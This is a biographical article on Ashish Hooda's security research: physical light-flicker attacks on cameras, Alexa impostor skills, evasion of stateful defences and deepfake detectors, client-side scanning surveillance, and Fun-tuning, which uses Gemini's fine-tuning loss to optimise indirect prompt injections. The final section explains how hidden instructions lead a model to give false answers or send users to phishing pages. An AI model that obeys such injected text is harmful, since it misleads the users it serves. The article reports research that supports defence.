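# Ashish Hooda: career and research on attacks against machine learning systems

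## Education and first papers, on cameras and voice assistants (2014–2022)

Ashish Hooda is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, who studies the security of machine learning systems. These systems learn their behaviour from examples, which exposes them to a kind of attack that ordinary software rarely faces, in which an outsider gives the system an input designed to produce a wrong answer, without breaking into the computer. Most of Hooda's papers either present such attacks or deal with defences against them. The early papers concern cameras and smart speakers, and the later ones concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nearly all are joint work with other researchers.

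Hooda studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi from 2014 to 2018, with a minor in computer science. Hooda's first job, according to a CV from the doctoral years, was in software engineering at Microsoft India, on a customer-service product, from June 2018 to July 2019. The work included a service for setting users' availability and a statistical model that distributed incoming requests among human agents. In August 2019 Hooda started a doctorate in computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which a later CV lists as ending in 2025.

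Hooda's home page as a student lists three professors. Somesh Jha works on computer security and on attacks against machine learning, and co-wrote one of the field's early papers, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016), with Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others. Kassem Fawaz works on privacy and security in everyday devices and services. Earlence Fernandes works on the security of computers connected to physical things, such as cars and smart homes. With Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and others, Fernandes co-wrote *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), in which stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to identify it as a speed limit sign. Fernandes later moved to the University of California San Diego and was still publishing with Hooda in 2025.

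### Models, loss and adversarial examples

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, is a model that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "coffee mug", with a confidence score. Training uses examples to adjust the weights, making small changes that lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one.

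An attacker can adapt this procedure by keeping the weights fixed, choosing a wrong label, and changing the photograph in whichever direction lowers the loss for that label. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong, though a person would notice little or no change. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), illustrates this with a picture of a stop sign. With faint noise added to the pixels, it still looks like a stop sign to people, but the model labels it a speed limit sign.

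How hard this is depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the right direction exactly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, so they must work by trial and error or, as Guesmi and colleagues describe, train a substitute model on those outputs and attack that instead.

Editing pixels also requires some access to the victim's computer, and an attacker with that much access usually has simpler ways to attack. Researchers therefore moved to physical objects that a camera would photograph, such as stickers on signs, patterned spectacle frames, and 3D-printed shapes with odd textures. People could see all of these objects. Hooda's first paper was an attempt to make a physical attack that people couldn't see.

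### Invisible Perturbations

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) changed the light falling on the object rather than the object itself. The paper appeared in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Hooda is joint first author with Athena Sayles and is listed second.

The attack depends on the rolling shutter found in most consumer cameras, which records an image row by row. The top row of the sensor starts collecting light, the next row starts a few millionths of a second later, and so on to the bottom. If a lamp changes brightness during this time, different rows record different amounts of light and the photograph comes out striped. People in the room see a steady light if the lamp flickers fast enough, because the eye sums light over a far longer time than a single row does.

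Sayles and colleagues put this into a short formula. The brightness of a pixel is the part that comes from the room's ordinary light, plus the part that the attacker's lamp would add at full power multiplied by a factor g, where for row y

g(y) = (1/t_e) × ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t_y to t_y + t_e.

Here f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, from 0 to 1; t_y is the time when row y starts collecting light; and t_e is the exposure time. g is the lamp's average brightness while row y collects light. It has one value per row for each of red, green and blue, so the attacker can only make translucent horizontal stripes. Because g is an average, a long exposure reduces the differences between rows.

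A longer exposure flattens the stripes. On the Samsung Galaxy S7 phone used in the study, each row starts about 10 microseconds after the one above. Suppose a lamp flashes a thousand times a second, on for 500 microseconds and off for 500. With an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, or 500 microseconds, a row that opens just as the lamp comes on gets full light, while the row 50 places further down opens 500 microseconds later and gets none. The photograph therefore has stripes of the highest possible contrast. With an exposure of 1/250 of a second, or 4,000 microseconds, every row is exposed for exactly four on-off cycles, whenever it opens, so every row gets half the light it would get from a steady lamp and the stripes disappear. A slower flicker would bring some back, but at this exposure two rows must be 400 apart before they stop sharing light. A picture 3,024 rows high has room for only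 seven or eight such bands, compared with about sixty at 1/2000.

The researchers searched for a flicker that fooled a classifier by writing the whole process from lamp to label as a differentiable formula, then lowering the loss for the chosen wrong label step by step. The lamp and the shutter are not synchronized, so the stripes might begin anywhere in the picture. At each step, the program therefore drew a random starting point, along with random rotations, distances, brightness changes and colour errors, and the signal had to work on average across all of them. The method requires the model's weights, so it is not a black-box attack. It also requires the camera's row time and exposure, though an attacker could prepare signals for the common exposure settings beforehand and switch between them.

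The attack was tested on ResNet-101, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In simulation, success depended heavily on which wrong label was targeted. The stripes made the classifier label a coffee mug as "perfume" 99% of the time but as "pill bottle" only 23%, and a soccer ball as a "thimble" in 10% of cases. The researchers therefore first ran a short attack with no target, to find which labels the stripes tended to produce, and then targeted those. With real LEDs and the phone, the classifier labelled the mug as "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from varying positions at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 at 1/750. It had labelled all the baseline photographs of the mug correctly. In a separate test of exposure settings, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time at 1/750 of a second or shorter, less often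 at longer exposures, and never beyond 1/250. Stronger room light also weakened the attack.

The 84% figure comes from favourable conditions: a label that suits stripes, a known model, a short exposure and a lamp that is strong for the room. The last two are hard to combine, because a dim room makes the lamp relatively strong but also tends to make a camera on automatic settings lengthen its exposure. The researchers set the exposure themselves in the experiments, but they imagine the attack being used in dim or controlled indoor light, for example through a hacked LED bulb that hides someone from a smart doorbell. The tests establish the physical effect well, but it is much less clear how often a doorbell would meet these conditions.

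Later researchers applied the idea outside the laboratory. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) pointed a pulsed laser at seven kinds of camera, with no control over the scene's lighting and no view of the camera's output. They found that well-chosen settings could hide up to 75% of the objects that a detector would otherwise find. They could not control where the stripes fell, so the attack could disrupt detection but not produce a chosen wrong answer. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) gives the lighting conditions under which a lamp aimed at the lens stays invisible to people.

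Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the hardest test, with a moving car, in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. They lit a stop sign with a flickering LED and drove past at about 10 km/h, adjusting the flicker to the car's position. In the best runs, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in up to 94% of frames. On average, it misread 81.5% of frames when the attacker knew the model's weights and 73.4% when the attacker did not. To choose which wrong answer it gave, the attacker needed a sensor clipped to the power wire of the car's camera. The exposure limit was nearly the same as before, with the targeted attack working at 1/750 of a second and shorter and failing completely at 1/250. This limit gives cars little protection, since a camera on a moving vehicle usually needs an exposure shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid blur.

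Defences have made some progress. Global-shutter cameras, which expose all rows together, would remove the problem but cost more. In a follow-up, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried software that looks for abrupt bands of colour. It caught 95.9% of attacked images from real roads, with false alarms on 1.5% of clean ones. A second program, which paints out the stripes, restored the right label for 70.8% of misread signs. Results were less consistent over whole drives, where the share of misread frames fell below 20% in about half the trials. Fixing rolling shutters would also not stop every attack that uses flickering light. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light against a different feature, the merging of several exposures into one picture, and severely darkened half of the frames from an iPhone 16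 Pro.

### SkillFence

Hooda's next paper, *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), was the first with Hooda as sole first author. It defends Amazon's voice assistant Alexa against impostor apps and contains no adversarial examples. The earlier camera paper, which involved a hacked light bulb and a smart doorbell, was already about both household gadgets and machine learning.

Alexa runs third-party apps, which Amazon calls skills, and a user opens one by speaking its name. Alexa enables a skill automatically the first time someone asks for it, so people don't have to install anything. But skill names can sound alike. A skill called "Phitbit" sounds the same as "Fitbit", a fitness service, so no improvement in speech recognition could tell them apart. An impostor that opens in place of the real skill can ask the user, who hears only a voice, for a phone number or an address.

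To test Amazon's vetting of skills, the researchers submitted a "Phitbit" skill that listed Fitbit's own web addresses for account login and privacy policy. Amazon's reviewers stopped them from copying Fitbit's graphics but accepted the addresses. At one point the reviewers complained that the skill did not work, because their spoken command had opened the real Fitbit skill. Amazon approved Phitbit after a further submission. The researchers never published it, and they reported the weakness to Amazon. Banning similar names would not have been simple, because they counted 8,978 skills that shared their opening phrase with at least one other, many for innocent reasons.

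SkillFence gets the missing information from the user's activity on websites and phone apps. Someone who says "open Fitbit" has probably visited Fitbit's website or installed its app, and has probably never used anything from Phitbit. SkillFence is a browser extension that reads the user's browsing history and list of Android apps, on the user's own machine, and matches them to skills. An impostor cannot fake a link from fitbit.com, so SkillFence accepts a skill as Fitbit's if that site links to the skill's page on Amazon. The extension then switches on the matched skill and switches off every skill whose name sounds close to it. To keep an attacker from planting a visit in the history, it counts only websites that the user has visited in several sessions, with at least three pages each time.

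This last step depends on Alexa behaviour that Amazon had not documented, so the researchers tested it with recorded and synthetic speech. In 106 trials with a synthetic voice and pairs of similar-sounding skills, Alexa opened the wrong skill 30 times by default. When the intended skill was enabled and the other was disabled, Alexa never opened the wrong one, but in 10 trials it opened neither.

For the full test, Hooda and colleagues collected browsing histories, app lists and skills from 116 Alexa users, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and replayed the data on test accounts. The users did not run the extension themselves. Hooda and colleagues report that SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills that a user would need. By their definitions, this is 100% minus the false rejection rate, the share of needed skills that SkillFence wrongly switched off, which was 9.17%.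 "Secured" overstates this, since a skill may stay on without gaining any protection. Wrong openings fell from 17 to 0 among skills that the system had matched, and from 23 to 6 across all the skills that these people used. In the remaining six cases, a web link or a trace of the user's activity was missing.

SkillFence's weaker result is its false acceptance rate of 19.83%. This is the share of potential impostors that it fails to disable, meaning skills that the user does not use but that sound close enough to ones the user does. Most of these skills are harmless, so the rate is not the chance that an attack succeeds. When SkillFence misses one, Alexa behaves as it would with no defence, so the user is no worse off, though they may feel safer than they are.

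The average of one in five probably understates the risk from a deliberate attacker, though. The gaps are largely with companies that do not link to their own skills, and anyone can look up which companies those are and imitate one. An attacker would have had many to choose from, since the researchers found links for 474 of the 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account. In the user data, they filled such gaps by hand, adding 72 of the 162 skills. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same 72 as the skills that did have links, so at least one of these statements is wrong. If the additions went into the test, an ordinary user in 2022 would have had less protection than 19.83% suggests.

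A stricter setting would not help much. SkillFence can treat more distant names as similar and switch off more skills, but people would lose more skills that they want, and the first set-up, which already took about an hour, would take longer. SkillFence would still be unable to protect a skill that it had failed to identify. The companies have to add the links to solve that problem. When the paper came out, one developer, the maker of the OurGroceries skill, had done so at the authors' request.

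## Testing systems that detect attacks, deepfakes and illegal images (2022–2024)

Four of Hooda's papers from these years concern systems that detect attacks in progress, computer-generated pictures or illegal photographs. The designer of such a system has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm, and much of this work measures the drawbacks of that choice.

### Stateful defences

A black-box attacker, who sees only a model's outputs, usually needs many queries to find an adversarial example, and most of them differ only slightly from one another. A stateful defence looks for these similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea with a system that stores each user's recent queries. A neural network converts each new image into a short list of numbers, called features, so that similar-looking images get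 similar lists. The system then averages the distances between the new image and its nearest neighbours in the store. If the average falls below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account.

Blacklight, a defence from 2022, refuses any query that is too close to an earlier one. It keeps one record of queries for all users, because an attacker who loses one account can open another. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for a wide range of attacks, including some in which the attacker disguised each query with a small rotation or added noise.

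In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and three other stateful defences, including the original one. Hooda is listed second of three joint first authors, with Ryan Feng and Neal Mangaokar. Using attacks that adapt to the defence, they raised the attack success rate from near 0% against the best defence to near 100% against all four, with a practical number of queries. The weakness is that an attacker whose query is refused learns that it was too similar to an earlier one, and so learns something about where the threshold is. The attacks also succeeded at a high rate against several modified versions of the defences.

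### Why catching more attacks means refusing more honest users

A defender might respond by treating more queries as similar. In the workshop paper *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), joint first authors Hooda and Mangaokar and their colleagues studied the resulting trade-off between the detection rate (the share of an attacker's queries that the defence catches) and the false positive rate (the share of legitimate queries that it wrongly flags). One threshold controls both rates. Loosening it catches more of the attacker's near-copies but also flags more legitimate pictures that happen to look alike.

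In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 legitimate queries a day and 1,000 from one attacker. At one setting, the defence catches 90% of the attacker's queries and refuses 0.1% of the legitimate ones, the false positive rate that Chen and colleagues aimed for. It therefore refuses 900 attack queries and 1,000 legitimate ones. At a more sensitive setting, it catches 99% of the attacker's queries and refuses 1% of the legitimate ones, or 990 and 10,000 queries. The change catches 90 more attack queries but refuses 9,000 more legitimate ones.

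The authors wanted to know whether a better-designed defence could escape this, so they looked for a ceiling on the detection rate. They began with a simplified model in which the defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if the rounded image equals an earlier one. Honest images are well spread out, each scattered around its own point on the grid, which is about the best case for a defender. The attacker takes an honest image and adds random noise of typical size β to every pixel value. The result is

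detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − false positive rate).

Here d is the number of pixel values, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that the noise moves one value by more than half a unit, which changes the rounded result if the value started as a whole number. For an image with a single value, noise of size 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the ceiling is 69%. It rises to 71% if the defender accepts a false positive rate of 10%, and drops to 39% if the attacker instead doubles the noise.

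This inequality is true but much looser than it needed to be, and for real pictures it sets almost no limit. Raising the chance to the power d gives the probability that the noise moves *every* value by more than half a unit, but moving one value is enough to evade the defence. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so that probability is practically zero and the ceiling is practically 100%.

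The second theorem drops the grid and covers any method of computing features that roughly preserves distance. If two images are a certain distance apart, their features must be at least K_L times and at most K_U times as far apart. With M for the average distance between two honest images, the theorem amounts to

detection rate ≤ the probability that the noise is shorter than (K_U/K_L) × M / (1 − false positive rate).

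In the proof, the threshold must be large enough to cover the noise in order to catch a noisy copy. But a low false positive rate keeps the threshold below a limit that depends on M, because legitimate images must fall outside it. An attacker can therefore evade detection by adding noise that exceeds this limit.

The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off but little about its size. Two unrelated photographs differ far more than a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it, so for small noise the ceiling stays close to 100%. Raising the false positive rate from 0 to 1% increases the length limit, (K_U/K_L) × M / (1 − false positive rate), by only about 1%. The theorem also counts false positives per pair of images, while a working defence compares each query with everything in its store. If two honest images match by chance once in a million comparisons, and the comparisons are independent,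 a store of a million queries would make the defence refuse about 63% of honest queries. The problem is worse when all users share one store, which Blacklight requires because attackers can easily get many accounts.

The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off than the theorems. Hooda and his co-authors took a million images each from TinyImages, a collection of 32-by-32 images, and ImageNet, and applied the feature methods of Blacklight and PIHA, another stateful defence. They measured detection on noisy copies of 100 images, at four noise levels. In every case a higher detection rate came with a higher false positive rate, and more noise made the trade-off worse for the defender. PIHA did better than Blacklight on ImageNet, which they link to a larger ratio K_U/K_L. That link is tentative, since neither method satisfies the theorem's smoothness assumption and a higher upper bound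 on the detection rate does not guarantee a higher rate.

Noise also hinders the attacker. In a further test, attackers who used noisier queries got a poorer estimate of how to change the image, and the loss rose less when they followed it. So a defence can slow down an attacker it fails to catch, though the four defences that Feng and colleagues tested still failed despite the delay.

### D4, a detector for generated images

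In *D4* (2022), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues tried to build a deepfake detector that was more resistant to attack. The paper appeared at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2024, again with Hooda and Mangaokar as joint first authors. It deals with pictures generated entirely by a model, chiefly by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Detectors could already recognise many such pictures, but an attacker could make a detector label a fake as real by adding faint noise to it.

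A common response is to have several detectors vote. This often fails because the detectors learn to rely on the same fragile details, so one change fools them all. D4 gives each detector a different set of the image's frequencies, which describe the wave patterns that make up the image, from broad shifts in brightness to fine texture. The researchers found that image generators leave traces across so many frequencies that a simple detector worked well with about 6% of them. They could therefore divide the frequencies among four detectors and still give each one enough information. They ranked the frequencies by how much an attacker could gain from changing them, then assigned them to the detectors in turn so that none would be an easy target. They also trained each detector on adversarial examples.

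An attacker now has to spread a limited amount of change over separate sets of frequencies. The paper proves that, if the four detectors are about equally robust and any one of them can raise the alarm, an attack can succeed in only about a quarter as many independent directions as it could against one of the four alone. The proof does not compare the four detectors with a single detector that sees every frequency.

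The main experiment for that second comparison used pictures of bedrooms, with fakes from a diffusion model called LDM. Six black-box attacks each tried to disguise 100 fakes, with up to 50,000 queries per attack, which would cost roughly $50 to $75 on a commercial service by the paper's estimate. The strongest attack succeeded 28% of the time against D4 and 93% against a single detector that used all the frequencies. At least one attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of three earlier ensembles. When D4 was trained separately on fakes from two other diffusion models, the best attack succeeded 15% of the time on one and 0% on the other.

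D4 gives up some accuracy on unaltered images in return. Its average precision on them, a score for how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures, was 93%, compared with 98% for the single detector. The score fell to 78% when random noise was added to the images, and to 83% after JPEG compression. On generators D4 had not seen in training, it fell to 70% and 79% for two diffusion models, and to between 59% and 67% for GANs, an older type of generator. Guessing would score about 50% on an equal mix of real and fake images.

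The robustness figures also need caution. The authors ran the six attacks at their default settings, and none was designed around D4's division of frequencies. They did try one attack aimed at frequency-based detectors, which had little effect. But Blacklight had also scored well against standard attacks before someone designed an attack specifically for it. The authors did not test whether D4 protects against an attacker who has its weights, and they note that it may fail on future generators that leave no frequency traces. The diffusion models in the tests date from 2020 to 2022, so the results don't show how D4 would handle images from the generators of 2025 and 2026.

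Hooda presented both lines of work to Google's AI Red Team in 2023, before joining the company. Hooda's CV lists one talk on deepfake detection and one on stateful defences.

### Client-side scanning

The last of the four papers is about detectors on people's phones. Many companies check the pictures that users upload against databases of known child sexual abuse images. Guthoff (2024) states in *Insights on Client-Side Scanning and Alternatives in the Fight Against CSAE* that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 32,059,029 reports in 2022, over 99.5% of them classified as abuse material. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, stops companies from making these checks on their servers. In slides for their conference talk, Hooda and colleagues point to a correlation between the introduction of this encryption on WhatsApp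 and Skype and a drop in reports. Preneel (2024), in *Cryptographic Policy and Client Side Scanning*, outlines a more general law-enforcement argument that warrants have always given the police access to information and technology should not change that.

Client-side scanning is meant to satisfy both sides by having the phone check each picture before encrypting it. Apple proposed such a system in August 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The check uses perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recolours a picture. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a criminal could evade the check by resaving the file. The system reports a match if a photograph's perceptual hash is close enough to any hash in the database. The study used two 256-bit hashes. Matching hashes could differ by up to about 75 bits for PDQ, which Facebook developed,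 and about 23 bits for SSCD-Hash, which the researchers built from a neural network.

*Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (2024), by Hooda (first author), Labunets and colleagues, examines what a government could do by corrupting the database. A government that wants to see inside a hotel room or another country's embassy, but cannot plant a camera there, could gather pictures of the place, perhaps from an online tour, and get matching hashes into the database. It would also arrange to receive whatever the system flags, through a law or an employee inside the company. Visitors who photographed the place would then send the government their pictures without knowing.

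Rotating a picture by just 5 degrees changes more than 10% of the bits in its hash, so one hash cannot cover a room. The researchers therefore sorted the hashes of many views into clusters and used the centre of each to match as many photographs as possible with a limited number of entries. A curator who checks submissions would reject pictures of a hotel room, so the attacker would submit adversarial examples that look like illegal images but have the required hashes. The researchers used harmless ImageNet pictures in place of illegal ones throughout.

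They tested four tourist sites, using public Instagram photographs, and two rooms they filmed themselves. Adding 1,000 hashes to a database of 500,000, or 0.2%, captured an average of 36.2% of visitors' photographs with SSCD-Hash and 23.7% with PDQ. The abstract's figure of "more than 30%" fits only the SSCD-Hash result. Capture rates ranged from 12.8% at the Leaning Tower of Pisa with PDQ to 77.3% in one of the rooms with SSCD-Hash. The company running the system would have little reason to notice, because the share of unrelated pictures flagged rose only from 0.412% to 0.474% with SSCD-Hash and from 0.218% to 0.267% with PDQ.

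An earlier version of the paper, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022), reported capturing over 40% of photographs by corrupting 5% of a database of 100,000 hashes, or 5,000 entries. It used looser matching, and one of its two hashes was Apple's NeuralHash. The published paper supersedes this figure, but the two results are closer than the percentages suggest, because the attack depends on how many hashes cover the place, regardless of the database's size. With 5,000 added hashes, the published results average about 42% for SSCD-Hash and 29% for PDQ.

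The comparison with a camera overstates the attack in some ways. The attacker sees only what visitors choose to photograph, and people in the picture lower the capture rate. When a person filled a quarter of the frame, the rate with the neural-network hash fell from 65% to 22%, and beyond about 35% of the frame it fell to zero, so a close-up selfie would usually not be captured. Moving the furniture after the attacker had filmed the room reduced the capture rate by 27% in relative terms for the neural-network hash and by 65% for PDQ.

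Better scanning makes the attack easier in most settings, which is the finding most relevant to policy. A system that tolerates changes can recognise an illegal picture after someone has cropped or brightened it, but that tolerance also lets each planted hash match more views of a room. Hooda and colleagues estimate that a threshold strict enough to prevent the surveillance would cut detection of moderately altered illegal images from about 40% to 2% with SSCD-Hash, and from 30% to 15% with PDQ. These numbers are rough, but the reasoning behind the trade-off does not depend on them. Here and in the tests with people and furniture, the published paper's figures for SSCD-Hash are the same as the preprint's for NeuralHash, so some may be left over from the earlier experiments.

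Auditing the database would help only partly, because an auditor would have to distinguish genuine illegal images from imperceptibly altered ones, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Even so, the authors take no position on deployment. They write that fighting child abuse material requires new technology, and that the possibility of surveillance does not mean client-side scanning should never be used.

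Others have drawn firmer conclusions. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson and fellow security researchers argue that scanning creates serious risks for everyone and is of doubtful help to the police. The Internet Society's 2024 policy briefing, *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services*, cites Hooda's study and urges Ofcom, the British regulator, to reject the technology. It also argues that an error rate of 0.01% across a billion messages would produce 100,000 false alerts for people to check. The thresholds in Hooda's study gave a rate of about 0.2%, twenty times higher. Hooda's CV lists the briefing under "Invited Talks, Research in News".

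Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom decides whether a scanning technology is feasible before accrediting it and requiring its use. The European Commission proposed scanning rules that critics call "chat control". Techdirt, which criticized the plan in its coverage of client-side scanning, reported after the summer of 2024 that the proposal still lacked the majority it needed among the 27 EU governments.

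## Prompt injection through Gemini's fine-tuning interface (2024–2025)

In the later years of the doctorate, Hooda worked increasingly on large language models and co-wrote two papers on weaknesses in their safeguards, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2024 and the ICLR conference in 2025. Another project from this time, an attack called Fun-tuning, instead makes the person using the model the victim. It targeted Gemini, the family of language models from Google, where Hooda now works.

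### Prompt injection and closed-weight models

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in text that a language model reads make it depart from its user's task. Researchers call it indirect when the instructions arrive in a message, document or web page that someone else wrote. For example, a user might ask an email assistant with access to the inbox to summarise the morning's messages, one of which comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. The model receives the request and the messages as one long text and has no reliable way to tell whose instructions count, so it may forward the statements.

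People have written most known prompt injections by hand. A vendor can train its model to resist a familiar wording, and the attacker then has to find another. A program could search for new wordings, but it would need a way to measure progress. An attacker who has the model's weights can use the loss for this, as in the attacks on image classifiers. Researchers had already built injections this way for language models with published weights.

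Gemini is a closed-weight model, meaning Google keeps the weights private. An outsider can send it text and read the replies, but the reply to a failed injection gives little sign of how close the attack came to working. Attackers could instead use the word probabilities that some vendors used to return with their models' replies, but vendors have since restricted that information.

Fun-tuning found another source. Its first author is Andrey Labunets, who had also worked on the client-side scanning study, and Hooda is third of five. They presented the paper in 2025 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Gifts from Amazon and Google paid for part of the work.

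### What the loss gives away

A fine-tuning interface is a service that lets customers train a vendor's model further on their own examples. A shop might upload a thousand customer questions, each with the answer its staff want the model to give. The service trains the model on these examples and reports the loss, so the shop can tell whether training is going well.

An attacker can use the same number. If the desired answer is the one an injection is meant to produce, a lower loss means the injection is closer to working. Fun-tuning uses this to strengthen handwritten injections by adding text, much of which looks like gibberish to a person. Google had not published how it calculated the loss, but the researchers needed only a rough guide. The stateful defences Hooda had helped to break leaked information in a similar way.

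### The test and its results

The researchers took 40 indirect injections from PurpleLlama, a collection of security tests from Meta. In each test, a user asks the model about a web page, a document or a piece of code that contains a hidden instruction. The instruction might tell the model to give a false answer or send the user to a fake password page. In one successful case, the user asked for the conclusions of a paper that found that exercise improves mental health, and Gemini answered that exercise has no effect.

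OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each attack had worked. Because Gemini's answers vary, the researchers repeated the scoring 20 times and averaged the results. They also rewrote the benchmark's questions to the judge because the originals were too lenient. For example, one injection instructed the model to state that some code would output 10, and the judge was originally asked only whether "10" appeared in the answer. A model that pointed out the trick and mentioned the number would have counted as fooled. Under the stricter question, the attack fails if the answer mentions a trick.

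As a control, the researchers ran the same program with random numbers in place of the losses, so it altered the injections with no information about which changes helped. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | Original injections | Random changes | Changes guided by the loss | Added by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |

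The loss therefore added about 21 points on each model, or eight to nine of the 40 cases. This was a little over half of the total gain, and the rest came from changes that did not require the fine-tuning interface. The researchers give a margin of about four points for the guided attacks, but it covers only variation between rounds of scoring. A different set of 40 injections might have given a rather different result.

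The total gain is also less certain than the 21 points. The program produced many versions of each injection, and the researchers counted only the best version's score, so some of those scores will have been high by luck. If 40 versions of an injection each worked 30% of the time, and a judge scored each of them 20 times, the best of the 40 scores would typically be around 50%. The original injections didn't have this advantage because each had only one version. In 15 of the 40 cases, the researchers had also added a phrase to clarify an ambiguous instruction before the program started. Both the random and the guided attacks had these advantages, so comparing them with each other is much fairer than comparing either with the originals.

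Luck in the scoring doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers also tried the injections from 1.0 Pro on a closely related version of that model, with the randomness in its answers set to the minimum. The original injections succeeded 42.5% of the time, those with random changes 62.5%, and those with guided changes 88.0%.

Results on other models are weaker evidence for the method. Labunets and colleagues report that text optimised against one Gemini model also works well on others, but text changed at random often transferred about as well. When the researchers tried injections from 1.5 Flash on 1.0 Pro, the guided versions succeeded 72.0% of the time and the random ones 71.5%. From 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Flash, the guided versions did better, with 56.0% against 45.0%.

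On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the study, guided changes worked only slightly better than random ones. Injections from 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time with guided changes and 85.5% with random ones, compared with 48.0% for the originals. The researchers suggest that 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions in general, including injected ones. They did not measure the loss on 2.0 Flash, so a guided attack made for that model might have done better, though it could have beaten random changes by at most 14.5 percentage points. This was arguably the more worrying result for Google, because closing the fine-tuning interface would not stop an attack that works with random changes.

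Success also depended on what the injection asked for. Attempts to send the user to a fake password page worked about 20% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash, which the researchers take as a sign that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. False claims about what a piece of code does succeeded 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro but 40% on 1.5 Flash. In every other category, the rate was above 60% for both models. The overall success rates mostly reflect wrong answers and misleading summaries. The researchers judged only the text of replies, so the results do not measure how often an assistant with access to a real inbox would forward anything.

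Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 had found automated attacks less effective. With internal access and 15 million queries, Google's testers extracted sensitive information in only 0% to 9% of attempts. Labunets and colleagues present their results as evidence that such attacks are more effective than Google's figures suggest. But the tests differed considerably. Google sought a single text that would work across many conversations, while Fun-tuning tailored its text to each case and usually had an easier goal. Both sets of figures can therefore be right, though the Fun-tuning tests more closely match the situation of an attacker who knows which document the victim will open.

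Fine-tuning was free at the time, and Google's other charges for the whole study came to less than $10. Each injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, mostly spent waiting for the fine-tuning service.

### Disclosure and Google's response

The researchers reported the attack to Google on 18 November 2024. The press covered it in late March 2025, before Google had announced any change. According to Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025), which credits Ars Technica with the story, Google did not respond directly to the technique. In a general statement, the company called defence against such attacks "an ongoing priority" and mentioned Gemini's existing protections.

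Some coverage overstated the power of the loss signal. Android Authority reported that the attack more than doubled the success rate on both models, which is true of 1.5 Flash (2.4 times) but not of 1.0 Pro (1.9 times). BGR's *Hackers Are Now Using AI To Break AI* compared the attack's 82% success rate on 1.0 Pro with a figure of "under 30 percent" for traditional attacks, which came from 1.5 Flash. On 1.0 Pro, the original injections succeeded 42.5% of the time.

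In early April 2025, about four and a half months after the report, Google narrowed the range of training settings that customers could choose. It told the researchers that attackers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs.

Labunets and colleagues had doubts about this kind of remedy. Developers need different settings for different amounts of data, and some of the settings that helped the attack can also make ordinary training more stable. A vendor could withhold word probabilities without losing much, but people who fine-tune a model need to see the loss. They add that a fine-tuning service is expensive to run, so a vendor can't easily afford to make it less useful. They also don't think screening customers' uploads for malicious text would be a complete defence.

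The trade-off is real, but the researchers probably overstate how hard it is to manage. Google kept the service and the loss reports and only narrowed the range of settings. OpenAI began enforcing a similar limit around January 2025, before the researchers had prepared any report for the company. Both vendors apparently found the drawbacks for customers acceptable. However, only the vendors know how many honest developers had been using the removed settings, and the statement that the change broke the attack comes from Google itself.

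In May 2025, Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that developers could fine-tune through the Gemini API, the service the researchers had attacked. This ended fine-tuning on the service for all developers, so the new restrictions had applied for two months at most. Google's help page *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, confirms that no model on the service supported fine-tuning and mentions plans to bring it back. It attributes the gap to the model's retirement and does not mention security.

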